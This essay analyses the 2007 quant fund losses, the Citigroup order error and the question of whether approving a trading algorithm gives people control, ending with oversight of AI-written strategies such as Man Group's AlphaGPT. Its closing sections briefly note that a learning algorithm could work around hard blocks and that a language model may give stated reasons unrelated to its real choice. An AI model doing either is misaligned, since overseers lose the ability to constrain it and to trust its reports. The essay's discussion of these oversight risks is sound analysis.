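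*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) quotes newspaper reports from the time. A key fund at Renaissance Technologies, which had one of the best records in the industry, was down 8.7 percent for the month. A Highbridge fund was down 18 percent, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 percent in a week. Goldman's chief financial officer said the bank was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. If returns followed a normal distribution, even one such day would be extremely unlikely in the lifetime of the universe, so the bank had misjudged the risk.

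### Crowding and regime shift

Crowding means that many firms hold similar positions, so when one sells in a hurry, the others lose money. A regime shift is a change in the statistical pattern that a strategy relies on. Suppose a strategy buys shares that fell yesterday, because such shares have usually recovered a little the next day. If they stop recovering, the strategy will lose money even if only one firm uses it.

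Khandani and Lo use a thought experiment to isolate the effect of crowding. Several large funds buy every share with an odd identification number and sell short every share with an even one. The strategy doesn't rely on any pattern, so no pattern can change and cause losses. But if one fund suddenly needs cash, it will sell its odd-numbered shares and buy back the even-numbered ones, and all the other funds will lose money.

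Crowding and a regime shift call for opposite responses, but they can look the same while a firm is losing money. After a loss from crowding, prices tend to recover once the selling stops, so the firm does well to hold its positions. After a regime shift, holding them may only add to the loss.

### Measuring the losses with a simple strategy

Khandani and Lo, both at MIT, had no access to the funds' trading records. They instead simulated a simple strategy on US shares from January 1995 to August 2007 and used its results as a measuring instrument. Each day, this "contrarian" strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better:

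wᵢ(t) = −(1/N) × [Rᵢ(t−1) − Rₘ(t−1)]

Here wᵢ(t) is the position in share i on day t, N is the number of shares, Rᵢ(t−1) is the share's return on the previous day, and Rₘ(t−1) is the average return of all the shares on that day. Suppose four shares returned 3, 1, 0 and −4 percent yesterday, an average of zero. For every $100 the strategy buys of the share that fell, it sells short $75 of the share that rose 3 percent and $25 of the one that rose 1 percent.

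The strategy makes money when yesterday's price movements partly reverse and loses money when they continue. A fund that sells a large portfolio over several days pushes the same prices in the same direction each day, so unusual losses on this strategy can reveal such a sale.

The simulated strategy returned an average of 1.38 percent a day in 1995, 0.44 percent in 2000 and 0.13 percent in 2007. Nobody could have earned the early returns, because they leave out the cost of trading thousands of shares every day. But the decline is real, and the researchers attribute it to more competition, better technology and calmer markets. It amounts to a slow regime shift, since the pattern the strategy relied on faded as more firms traded on it.

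Funds made up for the lower returns by borrowing. A fund's leverage is the value of its purchased shares plus its short positions, divided by its own capital, so $4 of purchased shares and $4 of short positions on $1 of capital is leverage of 8 to 1. The basic simulation uses 2 to 1. Matching its 1998 return would have taken almost 8 to 1 in 2006 and 9 to 1 in 2007.

| Day in August 2007 | Contrarian strategy | Contrarian strategy at 8-to-1 leverage | S&P 500 index |
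|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

With leverage of 8 to 1, the loss over the three bad days was:

4.64% + 11.33% + 11.43% = 27.4%

A fund that reduced its positions each evening to match its shrinking capital would have lost slightly less, about 25 percent. Without the extra leverage, the strategy lost only 0.43 percent over the whole week, so a manager who looked at weekly results would have seen nothing unusual.

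### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo think that a rapid sale, or unwinding, of one or more large portfolios caused the losses. Their account has five steps:

1. The owner of a large market-neutral portfolio needed cash or wanted to reduce risk, possibly after losing money on American mortgages. Shares were easier to sell than mortgage investments.
2. The owner sold its shares and bought back its short positions within a couple of days, which moved prices against anyone with similar positions.
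3. Many other funds had similar positions, because they had searched the same historical data for patterns and often used the same commercial risk software.
4. These funds cut their own positions on Wednesday and Thursday, either by choice or because their lenders insisted, and so deepened the losses.
5. By Friday the selling had largely stopped, and prices recovered much of the ground they had lost. Investors with spare cash may have helped by buying what now looked cheap.

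The stock market rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so ordinary share funds were probably not the main sellers. The rebound suggests that prices had fallen because somebody needed to sell, since bad news about the companies would have kept prices down.

### Evidence from individual trades

In a second paper, also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2008), the two researchers looked for traces of the selling in about 805 million trades from July to September 2007. They built five portfolios, each based on a measure that computer-driven funds commonly use. Three measures identify shares that look cheap relative to the company's book value, earnings or cash flow, and the other two identify shares with rising prices or improving earnings. Each portfolio bought the tenth of shares that scored highest on its measure and sold short the tenth that scored lowest.

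If funds were unwinding portfolios like these, trading should have been unusually heavy in shares with very high or very low scores. The researchers therefore calculated how well the five measures could explain each day's differences in trading activity between shares. The measures never explained more than 5 percent of those differences in the first half of 2007, but they explained over 10 percent in early August.

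They simulated a faster strategy to find out more precisely when the selling happened. It bought the biggest losers of the previous five minutes and sold short the biggest winners, much as a market maker would, and it normally made steady profits. Its results and the movements of the five portfolios suggested two waves of selling, one on 1 August from about 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. and a longer one on 6 August from the opening until about 1 p.m. By 8 August the fast strategy was losing money in every group of shares they tried, whether grouped by size, industry or score.

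Khandani and Lo suspect that market makers made things worse by withdrawing on 8 August. Hedge funds had taken over much of market making, and unlike an exchange's official market makers, they could stop at any time. With fewer of them willing to buy, each sale would push prices down further. This is the weakest part of the account, because the estimated effect of a trade on prices did not jump until 10 August, when the recovery had already begun.

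The prices, volumes and rebound are direct evidence, but the rest is circumstantial. The researchers call their inferences "indirect, tentative, and speculative". They could not identify the seller, show that a lender had forced the sale, or observe any market maker leaving. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but a year later they doubted that even those directly involved had understood the wider situation.

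They also suggest that several managers may instead have independently decided at the start of August to borrow less, without realising how many others held the same shares. The first sales would then have been voluntary, but crowding would still explain the losses.

A regime shift may also have contributed. The portfolios of cheap shares had been declining since the start of July. Cheap companies are often in financial difficulty and suffer when credit is scarce, so investors may have revalued them. Khandani and Lo favor unwinding as the explanation because trading volumes were unusual, but both could have happened at once. Revaluation cannot easily explain why the contrarian strategy lost so much in three days and then recovered most of it in one.

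Early studies from investment banks, which Khandani and Lo review, also blamed funds for reducing their borrowing at the same time. Goldman Sachs Asset Management found similar losses in Japan, the UK and the rest of Europe, and thought there had been no obvious warning signs. The trade data give some reason to doubt that, because trading had clearly become harder well before the worst losses. By one estimate, a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved a share's price as much as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July, though the exact figures depend heavily on the formula used.

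### What an approver could have caught

On this account, the funds could have lost money without any mistake in their code, and a reviewer could have read every line without finding the danger. An honest backtest, free of overfitting, could also have missed it, because a history of share prices does not record who owns the shares. Even a backtest that included well-chosen periods of stress might have misled an approver. Khandani and Lo found no sign of stress in their strategy in August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was heading for collapse, so a backtest covering the best-known hedge fund crisis of the previous decade would have been reassuring.

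An approver could still have asked what would happen if similar funds sold at the same time. Suppose a fund holds positions worth 1 percent of a day's trading in each share, and each share's daily volatility is 2 percent. Selling everything would move each price by about 0.5 × 2% × √0.01 = 0.1 percent, according to the square-root law with its typical multiplier of 0.5. With leverage of 8 to 1, the fund would lose 0.8 percent of its capital. The table shows the loss if other funds of the same size sell the same positions at the same time.

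| Funds selling | Share of a day's trading | Price change | Loss of capital at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 25 | 25% | 0.5% | 4% |
| 100 | 100% | 1% | 8% |

The approver could calculate the top row from the fund's own records, but the other rows depend on how many similar funds exist. The approver could have made a rough guess from one commercial database, which listed just over 100 equity market-neutral funds in mid-2007, although funds joined it voluntarily and many of the best-known ones had not. A backtest based only on the fund's own orders would have given a figure of only 0.8 percent.

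An approver who took this seriously might have insisted on leverage of 4 to 1, which would have halved the losses that August. It would also have halved the fund's returns in the years before, while competitors kept theirs. Khandani and Lo compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, because the funds would all be safer if they borrowed less, but each one gains by borrowing more than the rest. They suggest a public body to investigate financial disasters the way American accident investigators study plane crashes.

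### Cutting positions or holding them

The simulated returns also depended heavily on when a manager overruled the algorithm. The table is for a fund leveraged 8 to 1 at the start of the week, and it leaves out the cost of selling.

| What the fund does | Result for the week |
|---|---|
| Closes all positions on Tuesday evening | −2.6% |
| Closes all positions on Wednesday evening | −14.0% |
| Closes all positions on Thursday evening | −25.4% |
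| Reduces positions each evening to return to 8-to-1 leverage | −5.5% |
| Holds the same positions all week | −1.7% |

Holding did best, and real investors seem to have had similar results. According to Khandani and Lo, short-term investors who reduced their risk during the month suffered most, while many long-term investors made money in August. But funds do not disclose enough to show which ones reduced risk and which held, so nobody can check whether the two groups were otherwise alike.

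Friday's rebound does not show that people should leave the algorithm alone, because nobody knew on Thursday evening that it was coming. If Friday had been as bad as Thursday, the fund that held its positions would have been down about 37 percent. The stock market had also just fallen almost 3 percent, so a manager had more reason than on Tuesday to think that something fundamental had changed.

Many managers had no real choice but to cut their positions. A fund that held the same positions until Thursday evening had lost a quarter of its capital, which raised its leverage from 8 to 1 to almost 11 to 1. A lender with an 8 to 1 limit would have made it sell about a quarter of its positions. Khandani and Lo call the cuts prudent but disastrous, because each made sense for the fund that made it, but together they added to the losses they were meant to avoid.

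An override is therefore most useful to a firm that can afford to hold its positions as well as sell them. Whether it can hold them depends on decisions it makes before the strategy goes live, such as keeping its leverage low, keeping some cash in reserve, and agreeing with its lenders on how they will treat a sudden loss. An automatic rule that sells after a 10 percent loss is a poor substitute, because with the simulated returns it would have sold on Wednesday, when many other funds were about to sell too.

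### Crowded trades in 2025 and 2026

Hedge funds had a bad week in April 2025, but losses in 2026 spread across more types of fund. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) reports figures from Goldman Sachs, which lends to many hedge funds and handles their trades. Human stock pickers, computer-driven funds and funds that combine many strategies each lost more than 0.8 percent on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October 2026. That had not happened on any day from the Covid pandemic to the end of 2025.

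October was the worst of these episodes. Computer-driven share funds lost 3.6 percent over the month and stock pickers 3.5 percent, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*. Goldman had not seen both groups lose more than 3 percent in the same month since it began tracking them in 2016. Both had bought heavily into companies benefiting from AI. Managers again cut their positions in response, and sales of shares they already owned outnumbered new short sales by four to one. In the week to 20 November, hedge funds lost over 3 percent more, their worst week since April 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*.

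In August 2007, computer-driven funds took almost all the losses. By 2026, stock pickers and algorithms were in the same trades, so a firm could no longer judge how crowded a strategy was by counting funds with similar software. The investment manager Bruno Schneller said that funds had been trading the same theme even when their portfolios looked different.

The losses in 2026 also lasted longer, which makes their cause less clear. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* mentions crowded AI positions and a reversal in momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising. The reversal would be a regime shift if it lasted. Investors had also become more sceptical about AI companies, and prices that fall for that reason may not recover when the selling stops.

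Market-neutral funds may have done worse on average in October 2026 than in August 2007. An index of such funds lost 2.48 percent in October 2026, on preliminary figures, while a different company's index lost 0.39 percent in August 2007. The two indexes cover different funds, and the August 2007 figure includes that month's rebound. Still, the comparison illustrates that the 30 percent loss at Goldman's fund was far from typical.

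Firms can now see crowding sooner. Khandani and Lo had to infer the selling from prices, whereas Goldman could count its clients' daily sales of AI shares in October 2026. An approver could use such reports to lower the limit on a strategy whose positions have become popular. But the reports cover only one bank's clients, and when a fund learns that its positions are crowded, other funds may have read the same report and be selling too.

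## Whether approving an algorithm gives control over its orders

A fund manager who approved a share-picking strategy in June 2007 decided how the fund would trade that August, but had no say in how many other funds would be selling the same shares. It is therefore unclear how much control approving an algorithm gives over its orders.

### Five premises

The argument that approvers do have control rests on five premises:

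1. The approver understands how the algorithm will behave.
2. The software that runs is the software the approver signed off.
3. Market conditions stay within those the approver considered.
4. The approver could have refused.
5. Someone can stop the algorithm before it does serious harm.

If the approver understands the algorithm, and neither the software nor the market has changed, the orders will be the kind the approver expected. The power to refuse makes the sign-off a real decision, and being able to stop the algorithm makes it possible to act when the approver was wrong.

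Nobody can predict each order an algorithm will place, such as whether it will buy 200 shares at 10:14, but an approver can know its limits, for example that it will never hold more than €10,000 of a share. Some approvers lack even this knowledge. In 2025, the FCA found compliance staff who knew too little about the technology to question developers. Better training would help, but it would not reveal rare failures. Even a year of trading without a disaster is consistent with an average of one every 84 trading days.

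Firms can check whether the right software is running. Knight Capital had old code on one of its eight servers, which comparing file hashes would have revealed. Firms also need to check that the limits on the software haven't been changed without approval. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup's London securities firm, traders in equity derivatives changed one maximum-value limit 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the firm's policy required.

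The premise about market conditions is the weakest, because an approver can't control the market. A firm can partly address this by programming the algorithm to stop when volatility leaves the tested range. But a market maker that stops in a volatile market removes a buyer when sellers most need one, and if many firms choose similar thresholds, they will all leave the market together.

Whether an approver can refuse a release depends on the firm. Some change boards in the FCA's 2021 study went a whole year without refusing a major change, and RTS 6 would let the head of a desk authorise an algorithm that the desk profits from. Senior managers could ask when an approver last refused a release, and whether anyone overruled the refusal.

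People can stop an algorithm that loses money slowly over several weeks, but they are too slow for a fast failure like Knight's. Even if someone had disconnected the router after one minute, Knight would have had about $150 million of unwanted positions, based on the average rate at which it accumulated them. Only automatic limits can act faster, and people have to set those in advance.

If the argument needed all five premises, and each had an independent 90 percent chance of holding, all five would hold only 59 percent of the time. But a good limit can contain the damage when one of the first three premises fails. At least one of those three would fail 27 percent of the time, so if the limit worked nine times in ten, an uncontained failure would occur only 2.7 percent of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because an approver who misunderstands an algorithm may also set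 its limits too high.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that choose their own targets. Some writers think commanders can keep control by planning an attack carefully. Others insist that a person must decide shortly before each attack. This disagreement is much like the one over whether to approve an algorithm or each of its orders.

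In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control. Neither requires a person to approve each act. They adapted both conditions from a theory of when people are morally responsible for their own actions.

The first condition, called tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the relevant facts, and to keep doing so if either changes. Good results so far are therefore not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

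The selling algorithm in the 2010 Flash Crash arguably had a similar flaw, because it responded to trading volume rather than the number of investors who wanted to buy.

An approved execution algorithm usually responds well to the reasons its designers turned into inputs, such as the client's price limit. Unless a person steps in, it will not respond to other reasons, such as the client's change of mind.

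The reasons may be those of designers or lawmakers, not only those of the trader who operates the system, so a price band that the trader dislikes can still be part of human control. People who disagree about whose reasons matter may therefore disagree about whether an algorithm is under control. Control also doesn't make an algorithm good, since a program written to mislead other traders could meet both conditions.

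The second condition, tracing, requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person who is involved in designing or operating it, understands it, and can bear moral responsibility for it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, someone who approves an algorithm in March can be responsible for an order it sends in November.

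RTS 6 requires a record of who approved each material change, so investigators can identify the approver. But a head of desk who signed without understanding the algorithm could satisfy RTS 6 and still fail the tracing condition. The approver does not have to understand everything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airline pilots, who rely on engineers and inspectors but should check before a flight that the aircraft will allow the actions they may need to take. An approver could likewise check before a release that the kill switch works and that somebody will be there to use it.

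They also argue that being "in the loop" is not enough for control, because the person may lack the information or options to make a useful decision. Citigroup's trader had enough options in May 2022, including a button that would have cancelled everything.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes three points at which the trader could have caught the mistake before the orders reached the selling algorithm.

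The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a basket worth $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that normally showed the basket's value. The price feed behind it was unavailable, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

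Next, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Reading all 711 at two seconds each would have taken about 24 minutes. The most useful warning should have shown the value of the whole basket, but it showed only that the system lacked the market data to calculate it. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden without scrolling through the list.

A final box then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". That value was about 3,400 times what the trader had intended.

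| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| In the basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by limits on single orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Stopped by missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls stopped or suspended about 93 percent of the basket by value, excluding the seven orders that failed because of missing data or a bank holiday. The trader's three checks stopped none of it. One automatic control, which suspended sales of a share once its price had moved 15 percent, was weaker than it should have been and so caught only eight orders. Staff had raised its threshold from 5 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

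The people monitoring the algorithm did no better. The desk on duty, which was covering for absent colleagues, received 284 alerts in six seconds about very large orders and passed none of them on. As the market fell, its staff called other desks and checked the news to find out why. A second monitoring team sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders.

The trader found the mistake at 9:07 on a risk screen that showed a large and growing short position where there should have been a long one. Cancelling the orders took several attempts and another three and a half minutes. The firm lost $48 million on the trades, and the FCA and PRA fined it about £62 million in total.

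This was an imperfect test of per-order approval because the same person entered and approved the orders, approved hundreds of them with one click, and relied on a field that was wrong. A second person who saw only the figure of $196 billion would very likely have refused to approve them.

An earlier loss at the same firm is harder to blame on a bad screen. The PRA describes a client who asked in May 2018 to move a holding of 3.5 million shares to the firm, which meant buying and selling that number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff saw the rejected purchase but didn't know about the matching sale. They split the purchase in two and resent the first part with no price limit, which was reasonable given what they could see. They noticed the sale's rejection only after the closing auction. Buying 2 million shares with no matching sale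 pushed up the price. It fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

The 2022 case also shows that approving each system separately may leave the path an order takes through them unapproved. The selling algorithm worked as the firm expected, and a reviewer might have found nothing wrong with it. But the PRA criticised the firm for testing its systems one at a time and never testing how an order passed through all of them.

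### Hard and soft blocks

According to the PRA, 65 of the 711 alerts in Citigroup's pop-up were for hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were for soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss.

ESMA considers hard blocks compulsory under RTS 6 and strongly recommends soft ones as well. A block does not count as hard if a trader or the trading desk can override it, even with a colleague's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit thoroughly. Traders must also not be able to avoid the block by splitting an order into smaller ones.

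A soft block has a lower threshold and is meant to make the trader think again. ESMA recommends that dismissing it require some effort, such as retyping the order details. Several soft blocks in quick succession should also alert the staff who monitor trading. Retyping the order might have helped at Citigroup if the trader had put 58 million in the right box the second time, because the system could then have flagged the difference.

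The most important control the desk lacked was a hard block on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The FCA found that such a block in London would have prevented the incident. The firm added one there eleven days after the incident.

Even a hard block at $4 billion would have let the trader enter a basket 60 times too large, worth about $3.5 billion. A much lower limit would block some genuine orders, and traders would keep asking for it to be raised. Soft blocks are useful for orders that are unusual but possibly correct, provided there are few enough warnings for the trader to read.

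A hard block is also a form of approval in advance. Somebody sets a limit before knowing which orders it will stop, and the trader cannot override it. Hard blocks stopped most of Citigroup's basket.

### Approving a rule or approving each order

People who approve a rule can spend a week on a question that a trader would have to answer in seconds, and can consult a colleague who disagrees. A computer will also apply the rule the same way all day, while a trader can get tired. And a firm can test a rule on thousands of past or simulated orders before using it, which a trader can't do with an individual order.

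The drawback is that a mistake in a rule affects every order. Compare a clerk who wrongly accepts 1 percent of 100,000 orders in a day with an algorithm that has a 1 percent chance of a fault that makes all 100,000 orders bad:

| | Average number of bad orders | Number on the worst day |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Algorithm | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Algorithm with a limit that stops it after 5,000 bad orders | 50 | 5,000 |

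The clerk and the unlimited algorithm are equally bad on average, but the algorithm is much more likely to bankrupt the firm. A limit makes the algorithm far better than the clerk on average, though its bad days are still worse than the clerk's. The comparison assumes that the limit works and that a clerk could process 100,000 orders.

Someone approving an individual order may also have newer information. A trader looking at an order at 10:15 might know that the company's chief executive resigned at 10:10. The person who approved the algorithm in March could not have known this, and the algorithm may be unable to take it into account. But the trader can use this knowledge only if there are few enough orders to consider each one.

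For ordinary orders, approving the algorithm seems to give people more control than approving each trade, as long as the limits are separate from the algorithm and somebody can pause it. Individual approval seems better suited to large and unusual orders, because there are few of them and a mistake is expensive. A desk with 2,000 parent orders a day could send the largest 20 to a second person for five minutes each, which would take 100 minutes a day. Citigroup's basket would have been the largest order that person reviewed.

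### Algorithms that learn after release

The comparison so far assumes that the algorithm stays the same after someone approves it, but some algorithms can keep learning from live trades. If one updates itself after each of 10,000 trades in a day, it will have changed slightly 10,000 times by the evening, and the approver will have examined only the original version. The approved version is then no longer running, even if nobody has edited the code.

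Many learning algorithms also have to experiment, which means occasionally choosing an action that does not look best to find out what happens. If an algorithm sends 10,000 orders a day and 1 percent are experiments, it deliberately sends 100 such orders into a real market each day.

A firm that retrains a model overnight can test the new version before the market opens, but it can't do this with an algorithm that learns continuously as it trades. ESMA also holds firms responsible for explaining how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and if an algorithm keeps learning, an explanation may be wrong within a month.

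An algorithm that learns can still be under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that machine learning could meet the tracking condition if the system responds to the relevant facts reliably enough for its purpose. But someone has to show that it still does so after each update. The safest arrangement is probably to let a separate copy of the algorithm learn from the day's trades, test that copy overnight, and leave the trading version unchanged during the day. The hard blocks should also be outside the part that learns, or the algorithm could find ways around them. A firm that did all this would adapt to the market somewhat more slowly, but its approver would again know which version was trading.

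### Strategies written by AI

AI can also write the strategy and leave people to approve it. Man Group, one of the world's largest hedge fund companies, has a system called AlphaGPT that does this for its computer-driven share funds. Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (July 2025) reported that the system searches data for ideas, writes the code for them and tests them on past data. Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery* adds that the firm had already approved several dozen of AlphaGPT's trading signals for live use.

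Ziang Fang, a senior portfolio manager at Man Group, explained the approval process in AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT*. AlphaGPT must state a hypothesis and an economic reason for it before running a backtest. Like human researchers, it may not reverse the hypothesis after seeing the results. It records a reason for each decision. People review every step, and developers read the code line by line before using it. The signal then needs approval from the same investment committee that judges human research. Once the signal is live, the firm compares its results with those from the research.

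These signals are fixed rules, so people can read them and firms can test them like any other signals. An AI-written rule that stays fixed may therefore be easier to control than a human-written algorithm that keeps learning. RTS 6 also applies to trading algorithms regardless of who wrote them.

The volume of ideas is a bigger problem. AlphaGPT can produce a viable research concept in minutes instead of days. A system that finished one backtest every ten minutes, day and night, would produce 144 strategies a day. If a committee could examine only four of them, something else would have to reject the other 140. If that selection were based on backtest results, and all 144 strategies were worthless and independent, the best would still be expected to show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.7 on one year of data. The committee would see only the luckiest strategies, and would need a record of all 144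 to correct for the number tried. Fang lists multiple testing among the problems the team met, along with hallucination (invented information) and lookahead bias, in which a backtest uses information that was not available at the time.

The reasons that AlphaGPT records also deserve caution, because a language model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice. They may not give the firm the full transparency that Fang claims. An approver can test a stated reason by changing the data it refers to. If the stated reason for a signal is that companies with rising customer orders do well, scrambling the data on those orders should make the signal stop working.

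AI authorship also makes the tracing condition harder to meet. A human researcher who proposes a strategy has usually thought it through and can answer the committee's questions. When AlphaGPT proposes one, the reviewers may be the first people to understand the idea. Fang says AlphaGPT's work is hard to tell from a human's except that the formatting is more consistent. Neat formatting could make a weak idea look more carefully considered than it is.

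Firms say they want people to keep the final decision. Man Group's technology chief, Gary Collier, said that human committees still vet the strategies AI proposes, according to WatersTechnology's *Man Group sees alpha-generating strategies from agentic AI*. At Bridgewater, another large hedge fund, a portfolio manager has to sign off any trade the AI system suggests, according to McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. Bridgewater's rule returns to approving each order, which is feasible if the system suggests a few trades a day but not if it suggests thousands.

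Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that by October 2026 some investment teams at Citadel had built AI versions of themselves to do independent research. Citadel still encouraged the teams that study companies to use AI to challenge their ideas rather than to have it come up with investment theses on its own. A Bridgewater partner called the security and operational risks of AI agents an unresolved challenge. Greg Bond, Man Group's chief investment officer, warned of "cognitive surrender", in which employees depend too heavily on what AI produces. An approver who depended on AI in this way would still sign every form, so the firm's records would not reveal the problem.

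Supervisors have said less about AI that writes strategies. ESMA's 2026 guidance on AI mainly covers the algorithms that trade, and US bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their model guidance. Most participants in the Bank of England's discussions saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI.

Almost everything known about AlphaGPT comes from Man Group's own staff, who have described the approval process but not how often it leads to a refusal. Several dozen approvals could be the best of thousands of proposals or nearly all of a hundred. The firm could publish how many proposals reached the committee and how many it rejected without revealing any of its strategies. Man Group hopes to make the system more autonomous and able to check its own work. If it succeeds, the committee will depend more on checks done by the system it is judging.
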